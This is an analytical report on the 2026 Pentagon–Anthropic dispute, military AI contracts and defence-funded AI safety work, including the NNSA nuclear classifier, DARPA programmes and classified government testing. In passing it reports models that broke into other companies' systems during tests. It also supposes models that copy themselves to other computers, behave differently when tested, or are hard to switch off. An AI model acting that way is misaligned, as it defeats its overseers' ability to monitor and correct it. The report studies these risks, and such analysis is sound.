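The contracts also require "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which the companies predict the dangers of their next models so that the Pentagon can prepare for them. These exercises, and seminars that Google was to give on responsible AI, are the closest thing to safety work in The Intercept's account. The exercises draw on what the companies already know, so they probably required little new research.

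Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the forecasting clause was "a very concerning development". OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during tests, and Khlaaf doubted that such developers were fit to help design the military's guardrails. She thought companies had a conflict of interest when reporting on the risks of their own products. She also thought their forecasts had little evidence behind them and were skewed towards risks that suited the companies, such as an AI arms race. She preferred to rely on independent assessors.

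The Pentagon should ask AI developers about China's next models, because developers know the most about what is coming and an independent assessor can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. But it should treat their answers as a supplier's opinion. Developers have a conflict of interest, since warning the Pentagon about a Chinese model also promotes their own.

### "Minimal refusal rates"

An updated OpenAI contract in the set, labelled P00003, calls for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". A refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. The clause would be unusually direct evidence of a military customer buying weaker safeguards if OpenAI had agreed to it.

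OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said that the document appeared to be an early draft from the Pentagon, that OpenAI "rejected that language", and that the signed contract doesn't contain it (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*).

The government has given conflicting accounts of whether the released document is the signed contract. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told The Intercept's reporters to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, then suggested that there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing"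 between the released papers and the real contract.

OpenAI and the government both signed a separate document on February 6 that indicates agreement to version P00003. This shows only that OpenAI accepted some text with that label, and a draft could easily carry the same label as the final version. OpenAI's account may well be true, but even on that account the Pentagon proposed the clause, so it is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted but not of what OpenAI did.

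A clause that asks for the minimum refusal rate also gives a developer a reason to make its model carry out dangerous requests. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 1,000 requests, a rate of 5 percent. Of those 50, 45 are harmless and 5 are dangerous. Fixing the 45 mistakes would lower the rate to 0.5 percent and make the model more useful without making it less safe. To lower the rate further, the model would have to carry out dangerous requests.

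Mistaken refusals are a problem for government users. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the standard commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, presumably because questions about dangerous diseases can look like attempts at misuse. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. A contract could have called for fewer mistaken refusals while keeping the intended refusals in place.

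### The January memorandum

On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued the Pentagon's AI strategy, the memorandum in which he ranked the risks of moving too slowly above those of imperfect alignment. He applied this ranking to the whole department. It may be right for a tool that drafts supply orders, but it looks much harder to defend for a system that chooses targets.

Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth also ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Such a clause lets the Pentagon use a model for anything the law permits and prevents the developer from adding its own restrictions. American law doesn't ban autonomous weapons, so a developer couldn't use its contract to keep its models out of them.

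The clause doesn't mention testing. It is less clear whether the clause affects safety training, because a model that refuses a lawful order blocks a lawful use just as a contractual ban does. The draft language sent to OpenAI, which appeared in a version of the contract from within a month of the memorandum, suggests that at least some Pentagon officials wanted to remove both obstacles.

### From negotiation to blacklisting

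Anthropic had worked with the Pentagon on good terms. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, while both restrictions were in force.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged drafts with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, from December to early March. Besides his public objection to surveillance, Amodei made a technical argument in his emails that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

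Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to an undisputed account by Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

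Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some agencies six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and banned military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company, including work unrelated to defence.

The formal determination followed on March 3. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

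### OpenAI's agreement and the other labs

OpenAI reportedly finalised its own agreement for classified networks on February 27, the day of the ban. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed". OpenAI told The Intercept that the agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes automated decisions and directing autonomous weapons.

OpenAI's limits are almost the same as those Anthropic lost its contract over, but they seem to differ in who decides what they mean. According to the extracts OpenAI published, the Pentagon may use the system for all lawful purposes, and the ban on directing autonomous weapons applies where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon could therefore loosen this restriction by changing its own policy, without asking OpenAI. Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even if the law or the policy allowed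 more.

The contract amendment of February 27 also lets OpenAI embed engineers in military units, including combatant commands, to help run the system. The government redacted the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section. In a memo that later leaked, Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's arrangements were "safety theater". He was criticizing a competitor that had just taken Anthropic's customer, and outsiders cannot check his claim because of the redactions.

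Google and xAI soon reached classified agreements as well. None of their released papers has an oversight section, but the government hasn't yet released the contracts for their classified work, which may include one.

Commercial competition weakened Anthropic's position. Hegseth could reject its terms because three other companies were ready to supply similar models, and he told Amodei so. If all four had insisted on the same two limits, he would have had to accept them, compel a company to drop them, or do without the models. *Cooperation on use restrictions* might therefore have worked where Anthropic's refusal alone did not, though competitors who agree on the terms they offer a customer may violate antitrust law.

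### The Pentagon's case and Anthropic's

The Pentagon's first argument is that elected leaders and the officers they command should decide how the country fights, because they answer to the public for it and a company's executives don't. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed the only outside brief for the government in the Washington appeal, made this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He wrote that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but it can't become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

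The second argument is that the military might not be able to rely on Claude in a war. Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Press reports in the court record link the episode to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael also said that in December Anthropic's leaders had offered exceptions to their restrictions if the Pentagon called to ask for them in real time, but a commander facing incoming missiles can't wait for a company's approval.

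Third, Michael argues that Anthropic keeps control of Claude after the sale because it trains every new version. It could build its own moral views into the next version, and the Pentagon might not notice until the model failed to do something in battle.

Anthropic replied that it knows better than any customer how its models can fail. It said its limits came from this knowledge and from its values, not from a wish to run military operations. Before the ban, it had told the Pentagon that it had no objection to the operation in question. It can't see the military's prompts, and it can't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. It had also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

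The Pentagon is clearly right that it can go elsewhere if it dislikes a supplier's terms, and Anthropic never denied this. The argument about real-time exceptions is also a good reason not to buy from Anthropic.

The argument about retraining is harder to accept as a reason for blacklisting one company, because every AI developer trains its new versions. The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic differed from other developers in having refused the Pentagon. But OpenAI says its tools refuse uses that cross its own red lines, so it could also train a future model to refuse something the Pentagon wants.

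### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the dispute went to two courts. Lin provisionally blocked the government's actions on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on August 27. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation in April. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it upheld that designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the opinion and the dissent.

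| Question | California, August 27 | Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a supply chain risk? | An adversary who may sabotage or subvert a system | Anyone who may manipulate a product so as to deny its function, whatever the motive |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Should Anthropic have had a hearing first? | Yes | No, a chance to respond afterwards was enough |
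| What happened to the designation? | Lin set it aside | It remains in force |

The courts could answer the first question differently without contradicting each other, because the 2018 law in the Washington case has a broader definition than the law in the California case, but they do contradict each other about the motive.

The evidence partly supports each court. Hegseth's threat on February 24 was conditional on a contract term and came before Amodei's public refusal, which supports the Washington judges. But a customer who only wanted different terms had no need to ban contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic. Michael's memo also says that the risk increased because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Most likely, the contract term started the dispute and the publicity made the punishment much harsher.

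Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington. She thought the law covered deceptive sabotage, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas also cited a "concern that the model is still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Amodei had used the same unpredictability to argue against putting Claude in charge of weapons. Unpredictability is a reason to test every supplier's models thoroughly, but it gives little reason to choose one supplier over another.

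### Claude's removal and the position in December

The Pentagon did not wait for the courts before moving classified AI work off Claude. Michael said on September 10 that it had moved about 90 percent of this work and would finish by the end of the month, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Lin's orders allowed this because they did not require the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic.

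Michael also conceded that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the leading developer can change from month to month. He said that users of Maven, the military's targeting and intelligence system, preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. He had a clear incentive to say so, but having several suppliers is sound policy. It also means that no supplier's restrictions will constrain the Pentagon much in future, because it can switch to another model.

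Other parts of the government continued to deal with Anthropic. In April, Amodei spoke with senior White House officials about Mythos, the model Anthropic had withheld because of its hacking ability, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress's wording pointed to a different kind of threat. The petition was still pending in late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to grant the petition because the full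 court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

So Anthropic enters December 2026 with one designation set aside and the other in force, and without its Pentagon work.

### Testing, staff and safeguards

In the dispute, the Pentagon wanted to remove two contractual bans, but nobody asked Anthropic to spend less on safety. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the bans. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Claude had played a part in the strike on an Iranian school, he said he didn't know.

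The court record shows that serving the military changed Claude's safeguards well before the dispute. Anthropic trains the commercial Claude to behave well, runs software that can detect and stop harmful activity, and requires customers to accept a usage policy. Claude Gov, the version the Pentagon had used since March 2025, kept the training but had a looser usage policy and only a limited monitor. The monitor gave each prompt a risk score that Anthropic couldn't see, and the monitor couldn't intervene.

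The obvious reason for the change is secrecy, because an intelligence agency won't let a company read its prompts. But the change increases risk even if every user is honest, because Anthropic can't learn from failures it never sees and nothing stops the model if it starts doing something harmful.

Working with the military also led to additional testing. Each time Anthropic supplied a new model, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested its security and compared its answers with those of people and other models before approving it. Anthropic neither ran nor supervised these evaluations. The AI Safety Index found that hardly any company obtained this kind of independent check for its public models. However, the military testers were presumably more interested in whether Claude would perform its tasks than in whether a stronger successor might escape control.

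There is less evidence about the other labs. Embedding engineers uses OpenAI staff, but nothing in the released papers indicates that those engineers came from safety teams. Neither The Intercept's account of the contracts nor Lin's account of the facts gives any lab's safety budget, headcount or testing time before and after a military agreement, so neither shows whether these changed.

The public record since February allows a rough comparison of Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic, which the Pentagon had blacklisted, withheld Mythos from general release in April. OpenAI, which had taken the Pentagon's business, paused some of its training in August and cancelled a launch in September. If the classified agreement made OpenAI less willing to accept delays, the effect wasn't large enough to prevent the pause or the cancellation. However, both companies were responding to problems with their main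 models and might treat a classified version differently.

Pentagon pressure probably wasn't why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, even though it did so on the day of the meeting with Hegseth. Hegseth was demanding something else, and Anthropic didn't cite him among its reasons for the new policy.

The rules that came out of the dispute could affect later safety work. The D.C. Circuit held that a supplier can pose a risk by manipulating a product to deny its function, whatever the supplier's motives. A lab that retrains a model to refuse dangerous requests arguably does this. Most such refusals would not concern the Pentagon, but a cautious legal department might advise against adding one to a military model.

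In June, Trump also barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on unless the government approves, Constantin reported. Soldiers have good reason to want this rule, since a model that changes during an operation is dangerous. But if a gap were found in a model already in military use, like the one SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals, the developer would need approval before fixing it, which could cause a delay.

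### What refusal cost Anthropic

Anthropic lost a contract worth up to $200 million and the chance of larger ones. Before Lin's first order limited the damage, defence contractors had begun looking for ways to stop using Claude. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers asked Anthropic what the designation meant for them.

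The largest figures in the case are Anthropic's forecasts. The company feared that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic made these estimates while asking a court for help, so they are likely too high. It also assumed that the ban on all business with military contractors would stand, but Lin struck it down.

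Anthropic's refusal may also have brought in customers. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store within days of the ban, though free downloads bring in little money directly. By August Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which would have been difficult if the Pentagon had severely damaged its business. It is still unclear whether the company gained or lost overall, because its revenue was growing quickly for other reasons and nobody can observe what it would have earned without the dispute.

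Other developers had to decide how to respond to Hegseth before any of this was known. If "multiple billions" means at least $2 billion, the loss Anthropic feared was at least 20 times the maximum its agreement could have paid in a year. A lab that could comfortably turn down the Pentagon's money might still give in to a threat of that size. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned her that the government's actions would discourage open debate about the risks of AI.

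## Safety work paid for or required by defence agencies

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about use restrictions, but defence agencies also pay researchers to study how AI fails. They also hold secret information about weapons that developers need to stop their models from helping people build those weapons. Some of this funding and information has led to real safety work, though most of that work wouldn't stop an AGI from escaping its developers' control.

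### DARPA's research on how AI fails

DARPA, which gave grants to several early AGI projects, also funds research on AI's weaknesses. A printed patch on a vehicle can make an AI vision system miss the vehicle, and an enemy who inserts false examples into a model's training data can do lasting damage. In 2020 DARPA's GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) began funding defences against such attacks. Researchers from IBM, Google, the University of Chicago and elsewhere produced free software for attacking a model and measuring how well it resists.

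Researchers have mostly tested attacks on AI in simulations or controlled physical settings, so the risks to AI already on the battlefield "remain largely unknown", according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness*. The programme of that name, SABER, is building a red team to attack AI systems and find their weaknesses. The programme's manager, Army Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, told DARPA that there is no well-developed way to assess AI systems already in use.

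The red team's targets are a ground vehicle with cameras and lasers and a drone with ordinary and thermal cameras, so it must consider how to fool several sensors. DARPA gives the team varying amounts of information about its target to learn how much inside knowledge helps an attacker. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) explains that the agency will form the red team by combining the groups it funds, so hacking specialists could apply without knowing anything about physical tricks.

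Shafto, who manages DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) programme, said in *Combining theory and benchmarks*, a talk at a machine-learning conference in 2026, that evaluation today relies almost entirely on trials, with essentially no way to predict how a model will perform in use. If a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, a statistician can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than 0.1 percent of the time. But that holds only for tasks like those tested, and only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. AIQ proposes to close this gap with mathematical theory that would guarantee performance. After a year, Shafto reported "promising avenues", so the guarantees are presumably still some way off.

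One AIQ contractor, the software company Kitware, leads the programme's testing and is building an evaluation toolkit called MAGNET. Kitware received $3.7 million, according to its *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025). That is less than 2 percent of the $200 million ceiling on each of the Pentagon's 2025 awards to AI developers. DARPA expected to make several AIQ awards, so the whole programme costs more than Kitware's award.

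Kitware isn't trying to build AGI, and GARD's tools are free to anyone. Programmes like these probably affect AGI projects by making safety work cheaper, whether or not the projects spend more on it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, cheaper safety work can reduce the risk as much as a bigger lead can. SABER may not have this effect, because DARPA has an obvious reason to keep the programme's best attacks from enemies, and therefore from everyone else.

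### The nuclear classifier

An AI developer that wants its model to refuse questions about building nuclear weapons doesn't know which questions are dangerous, because the answers are classified. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the nuclear stockpile, has that information.

According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), staff at the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began trying to get dangerous information out of Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. They did this in a top secret computing environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. After a year of this testing, NNSA and Anthropic built a classifier, a separate AI system that labels conversations about nuclear matters as harmless or concerning.

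The NNSA gave Anthropic an unclassified list of warning signs and some example prompts, and Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. The NNSA couldn't share classified information to test it, and Anthropic wouldn't share its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore generated artificial prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, and the NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly. The two then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

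Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts, raised no false alarms and was right 96.2 percent of the time overall. The misses were therefore 5.2 percent of the concerning prompts and 3.8 percent of all prompts, which implies that nearly three quarters of the prompts were concerning. Of about 300 prompts, around 220 were concerning, of which the classifier missed about 11, and only about 80 were harmless.

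Eighty harmless prompts are too few to establish that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3 percent of harmless prompts would still have roughly a one in eleven chance of flagging none of the 80. The false alarm rate matters because almost nobody who talks to Claude is building a bomb. If 100 conversations in a million are concerning and the false alarm rate is 0.1 percent, the classifier would catch about 95 of the 100 but also flag about 1,000 harmless conversations.

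Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic. It flagged some conversations about nuclear weapons that were prompted by news from the Middle East. A second system, which summarises flagged conversations together, identified these as discussions of current events. The classifier also caught dangerous prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who were sending them as part of their routine work and didn't know it was running. Those prompts were a better test than the artificial ones, but Anthropic reports no figures for that test.

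This is the best example so far of a defence agency increasing safety work at an AGI project. Anthropic could have hired physicists, but it could not have bought the list. It also planned to share the method with other developers through their industry body, so that competitors could do the same with the NNSA's help. However, the method deals with only one kind of misuse, and a model that had escaped Anthropic's control would presumably not be running behind the company's filters.

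### Government testers with security clearances

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar work on a larger scale. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That month it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing in classified environments. Developers often give CAISI models with reduced safeguards or none.

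CAISI, a civilian body, runs a task force that includes the Pentagon's AI office, the National Security Agency (NSA) and ten of the Energy Department's laboratories. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists nuclear, chemical and biological security, hacking and conventional military capabilities among the task force's subjects. The members lend their experts and equipment, which subsidises the developers' own testing.

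Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, had access to the company's systems at several stages of development. They found ways around the safeguards, and Anthropic fixed the weaknesses. Early access allows testers' findings to change a model, which is often impractical when testing starts only a few days before launch.

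National security agencies can also delay safety testing. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until American systems were secure against them (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). This precaution is reasonable if a model can break into government computers. But SecureBio had GPT-6.2 Astra for only 22 days before launch, and on a similar schedule, a team that had to wait for access might have almost no time to test.

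A tester whose work is classified also needs some independence if outsiders are to believe its results. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said that staff at CAISI, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were informally reporting to a White House office. Nobody has shown that this altered a test result, but it would be hard to rule out because so much of the work is classified.

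### The undisclosed framework of August 2026

In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to design a way for the government to examine powerful models before release. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), calls for classified tests of hacking ability. The director of the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licence requirement.

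On August 4 officials reviewed a draft safety framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and others. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) also lists Google. The White House didn't plan to publish the framework. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers were attacking an "ad-hoc" strategy and that the companies were proposing ideas to keep getting federal contracts. If so, the prospect of those contracts was giving the companies a reason to offer safety measures, as the optimistic view of military sponsorship predicts. By September 10 the framework was final but still unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

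Some of the secrecy makes the work possible. If a test of hacking ability were published, a developer could train its model to do well on it, and the test might point criminals to weaknesses in real systems. Companies are also more willing to hand over an unreleased model if they know it won't leak. Two organisations were able to produce the nuclear classifier because they found a way to work together without showing each other everything.

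The White House could publish the framework's rules without revealing any test questions. It could disclose how capable a model must be before the NSA examines it, how many models the NSA has examined, for how long, and how often a developer changed something as a result. Without those facts, outsiders can't tell whether the NSA spent 30 days testing a model rigorously or left it untested. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to keep the framework private "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

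Secret rules can also favour the companies that have read them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, describes the complaint that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, says that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A small lab that doesn't know the threshold can't prepare for it. A Semafor columnist agreed that nobody approves drugs or cars by secret methods, but suspected, perhaps rightly, that there was not yet much of a method to hide, which is hardly more reassuring.

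The government had already shown that it could compel companies as well as ask them. In June, Forlini writes, it effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by placing them under export controls, then worked with the company to strengthen security before making them available. The delay counts as safety investment, even though Anthropic didn't volunteer it. It is also the clearest sign that security officials can impose delays that competition would discourage.

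### New orders for testing and fewer people to check it

Three days after that executive order, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in defence and intelligence. White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires the AI that these agencies adopt to have four properties:

| Property | Definition in the memorandum, in brief |
|---|---|
| Reliability | The system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions |
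| Robustness | It keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, including ones it wasn't meant for |
| Steerability | People can shape its internal behaviour towards given objectives |
| Controllability | People can monitor it and take corrective action |

The memorandum directed agencies to prioritize research on all four. It gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard methods for testing AI, and it called for a test range if Congress funds it. It also ordered an update of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, within 90 days.

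Commentators disagree about whether Trump's national security AI memo puts speed ahead of safeguards. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) is consistent with that reading, since it dismisses the Biden administration's version as outdated and a burden on adoption. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* is more favourable. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memo treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity than change in the policy, but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry it out.

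Nguyen also points out that the Biden administration routed testing through a civilian standards body, whereas the new approach brings testing in-house and makes assurance a term of the contract. This gives the tests more force, because an agency can refuse to buy a system that fails. It also means that the organisation in a hurry to use a model decides whether it has passed.

The Pentagon's independent check on new weapons is weaker than it used to be. Congress created the Pentagon's operational testing office in 1983 so that someone other than the armed services would judge whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. The office reports to Congress as well as to the defence secretary. In December 2024 it issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46.

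Hegseth said that an internal review had found redundant work and work the law didn't require, that this hampered getting good systems to troops quickly, and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. His argument has some merit, since the services run most of the tests themselves and a second layer of review takes time. But the savings come to over $6 million for each of the 48 lost posts, so they can't be mainly salaries. Most of the money must have paid for outside help, analysis or test projects.

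The cut reduced independent checking of the systems the military fields, but didn't directly affect the testing AI developers do before they sell. It weakens the argument that armed forces are demanding customers who force developers to be careful, because they can only do that if someone has the staff and authority to say a system isn't ready. The Pentagon's January 2026 memorandum, which gave instructions to clear away "blockers" in testing, also pushed for less checking.

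### Race talk and the standards for defence systems

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West had predicted something similar in April 2025. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* starts with Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped found the formal study of risk. Starr wanted society to decide how much danger it would accept from a technology, and engineers to work out whether a design stayed within that limit. For nuclear power, he proposed a maximum of 100 deaths a year per million people, with a design target far below that.

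AI has no such limit. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that developers have set their own standards instead and used the supposed race with China to justify them. If falling behind is the worst outcome, any test that slows adoption looks like a threat to national security. Developers have also adopted terms from safety engineering. A "safety case" traditionally means a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular job in a particular setting. Google DeepMind's framework uses the term for something closer to a way of setting targets. An official who assumes the term has its traditional meaning may approve a system that has never met the traditional standard.

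Engineers rate protective systems on four levels, which show what a real threshold looks like. A system at the lowest level fails 1 to 10 percent of the times it is needed, and one at the highest fails 0.001 to 0.01 percent of the time. The nuclear classifier missed 5.2 percent of concerning prompts, so it would reach only the lowest level. The comparison is a bit unfair, because the classifier is one of several layers and Claude is also trained to refuse. But to demonstrate the highest level by testing alone, Anthropic would need about 30,000 concerning prompts in a row without a miss, and it had a couple of hundred.

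Their main military example is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to work out how to evaluate generative AI. By their account, it tested for general abilities instead of fitness for particular missions, and it ended with the creation of a new unit for rapid experimentation. They contrast this with aircraft certification, in which regulators approve a specific design for specific conditions rather than vehicles in general.

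The argument about vocabulary is persuasive, and anyone buying AI for a weapon should insist on tests for that weapon. The claim that talk of an AI race causes lower standards is harder to establish. Khlaaf and Myers West don't compare testing before and after such talk began, and Hegseth justified his cut with efficiency and quick delivery, which secretaries of defence wanted long before anyone spoke of an AI race. Their best example also partly counts against the claim, because Starr developed strict methods in the middle of a nuclear arms race. Rivalry doesn't have to lower standards if engineers and elected officials are determined to maintain them.

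They are least convincing on loss of control, which they treat as speculation that distracts from ordinary engineering. Nolan reports that by August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed that a model broke into another company's systems during testing. Those models weren't part of any weapon or mission, so a test designed around a mission would not have caught the problem.

### Reliability for a mission and staying in control

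A targeting system that works 99.99 percent of the time is reliable, and nothing about that figure shows whether its operators could stop it if it began pursuing some other goal. A model could also complete every mission it was given while quietly copying itself to other computers. Defence agencies mostly pay for the first kind of assurance, and the second is what matters most for AGI. Some of their work serves both:

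| Work | Reliability for a mission | Preventing loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| SABER | Yes, against enemy interference | Very little |
| AIQ | Yes | Yes, if its guarantees cover models that behave differently under test |
| Nuclear classifier | No, it prevents misuse | No |
| Classified tests of hacking ability | Indirectly, by helping to protect military networks | Partly, because an escaping model would need to hack |
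| Controllability research under NSPM-11 | Yes | Yes, if it extends to models much stronger than today's |

Controllability research is probably the most valuable item in the table, because commanders and AGI developers both need to notice when a system is going wrong and be able to correct it. It has also produced the fewest results so far. AIQ could be as useful, but it is much easier to imagine a theory that predicts how often a model makes unintentional mistakes than one that covers a model that can detect when it is being tested.

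The two aims can also conflict. An army wants a system that keeps running when an enemy tries to shut it down, and NSPM-11 directs agencies to ensure that no supplier can disable one either. Someone trying to contain a dangerous model wants it to be easy to switch off. The military can meet both aims if it keeps its own working off switch and has people who know when to use it.

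## Chinese developers and the argument from rivalry with China

OpenAI and Anthropic answer to the same government and compete for many of the same customers, so comparing them can't show how a different state or market would affect safety investment. Chinese developers work under a state that can legally require their help, and they are short of advanced chips. They also affect what American developers spend on safety, because American politicians cite Chinese competition as a reason not to slow down.

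### Military ties, mostly alleged

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation to support the state's intelligence work. The armed forces may therefore be able to get help from a Chinese developer that has no defence contract. The Pentagon's threats against Anthropic showed that American developers aren't fully independent either, but Anthropic was able to sue the Pentagon and win part of its case.

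Most of what outsiders know about Chinese companies' military ties comes from American officials. In June 2025 one of them told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations, and that the company appeared in more than 150 procurement records of the armed forces and their suppliers. DeepSeek did not respond. The records are weak evidence that DeepSeek works with the military, because it publishes its models' weights and an army unit can download and run a model without the company knowing. They mainly show that the army wants the model. Willing support would be a real tie, but the only evidence for it is the official's statement.

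The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that a White House memo accused Alibaba of giving the Chinese military technical help with operations against American targets. Alibaba called the claims completely false. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department restricted American exports to Zhipu, now called Z.ai, on the grounds that it was helping to modernise China's armed forces. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis.

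Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, is harder to classify. State backing alone doesn't show a military link, so GCRI's code of "unspecified" would probably fit it best. By contrast, the two Chinese institutes that GCRI listed as military-linked in 2020 had a known partnership with a military academy.

### Published safety work

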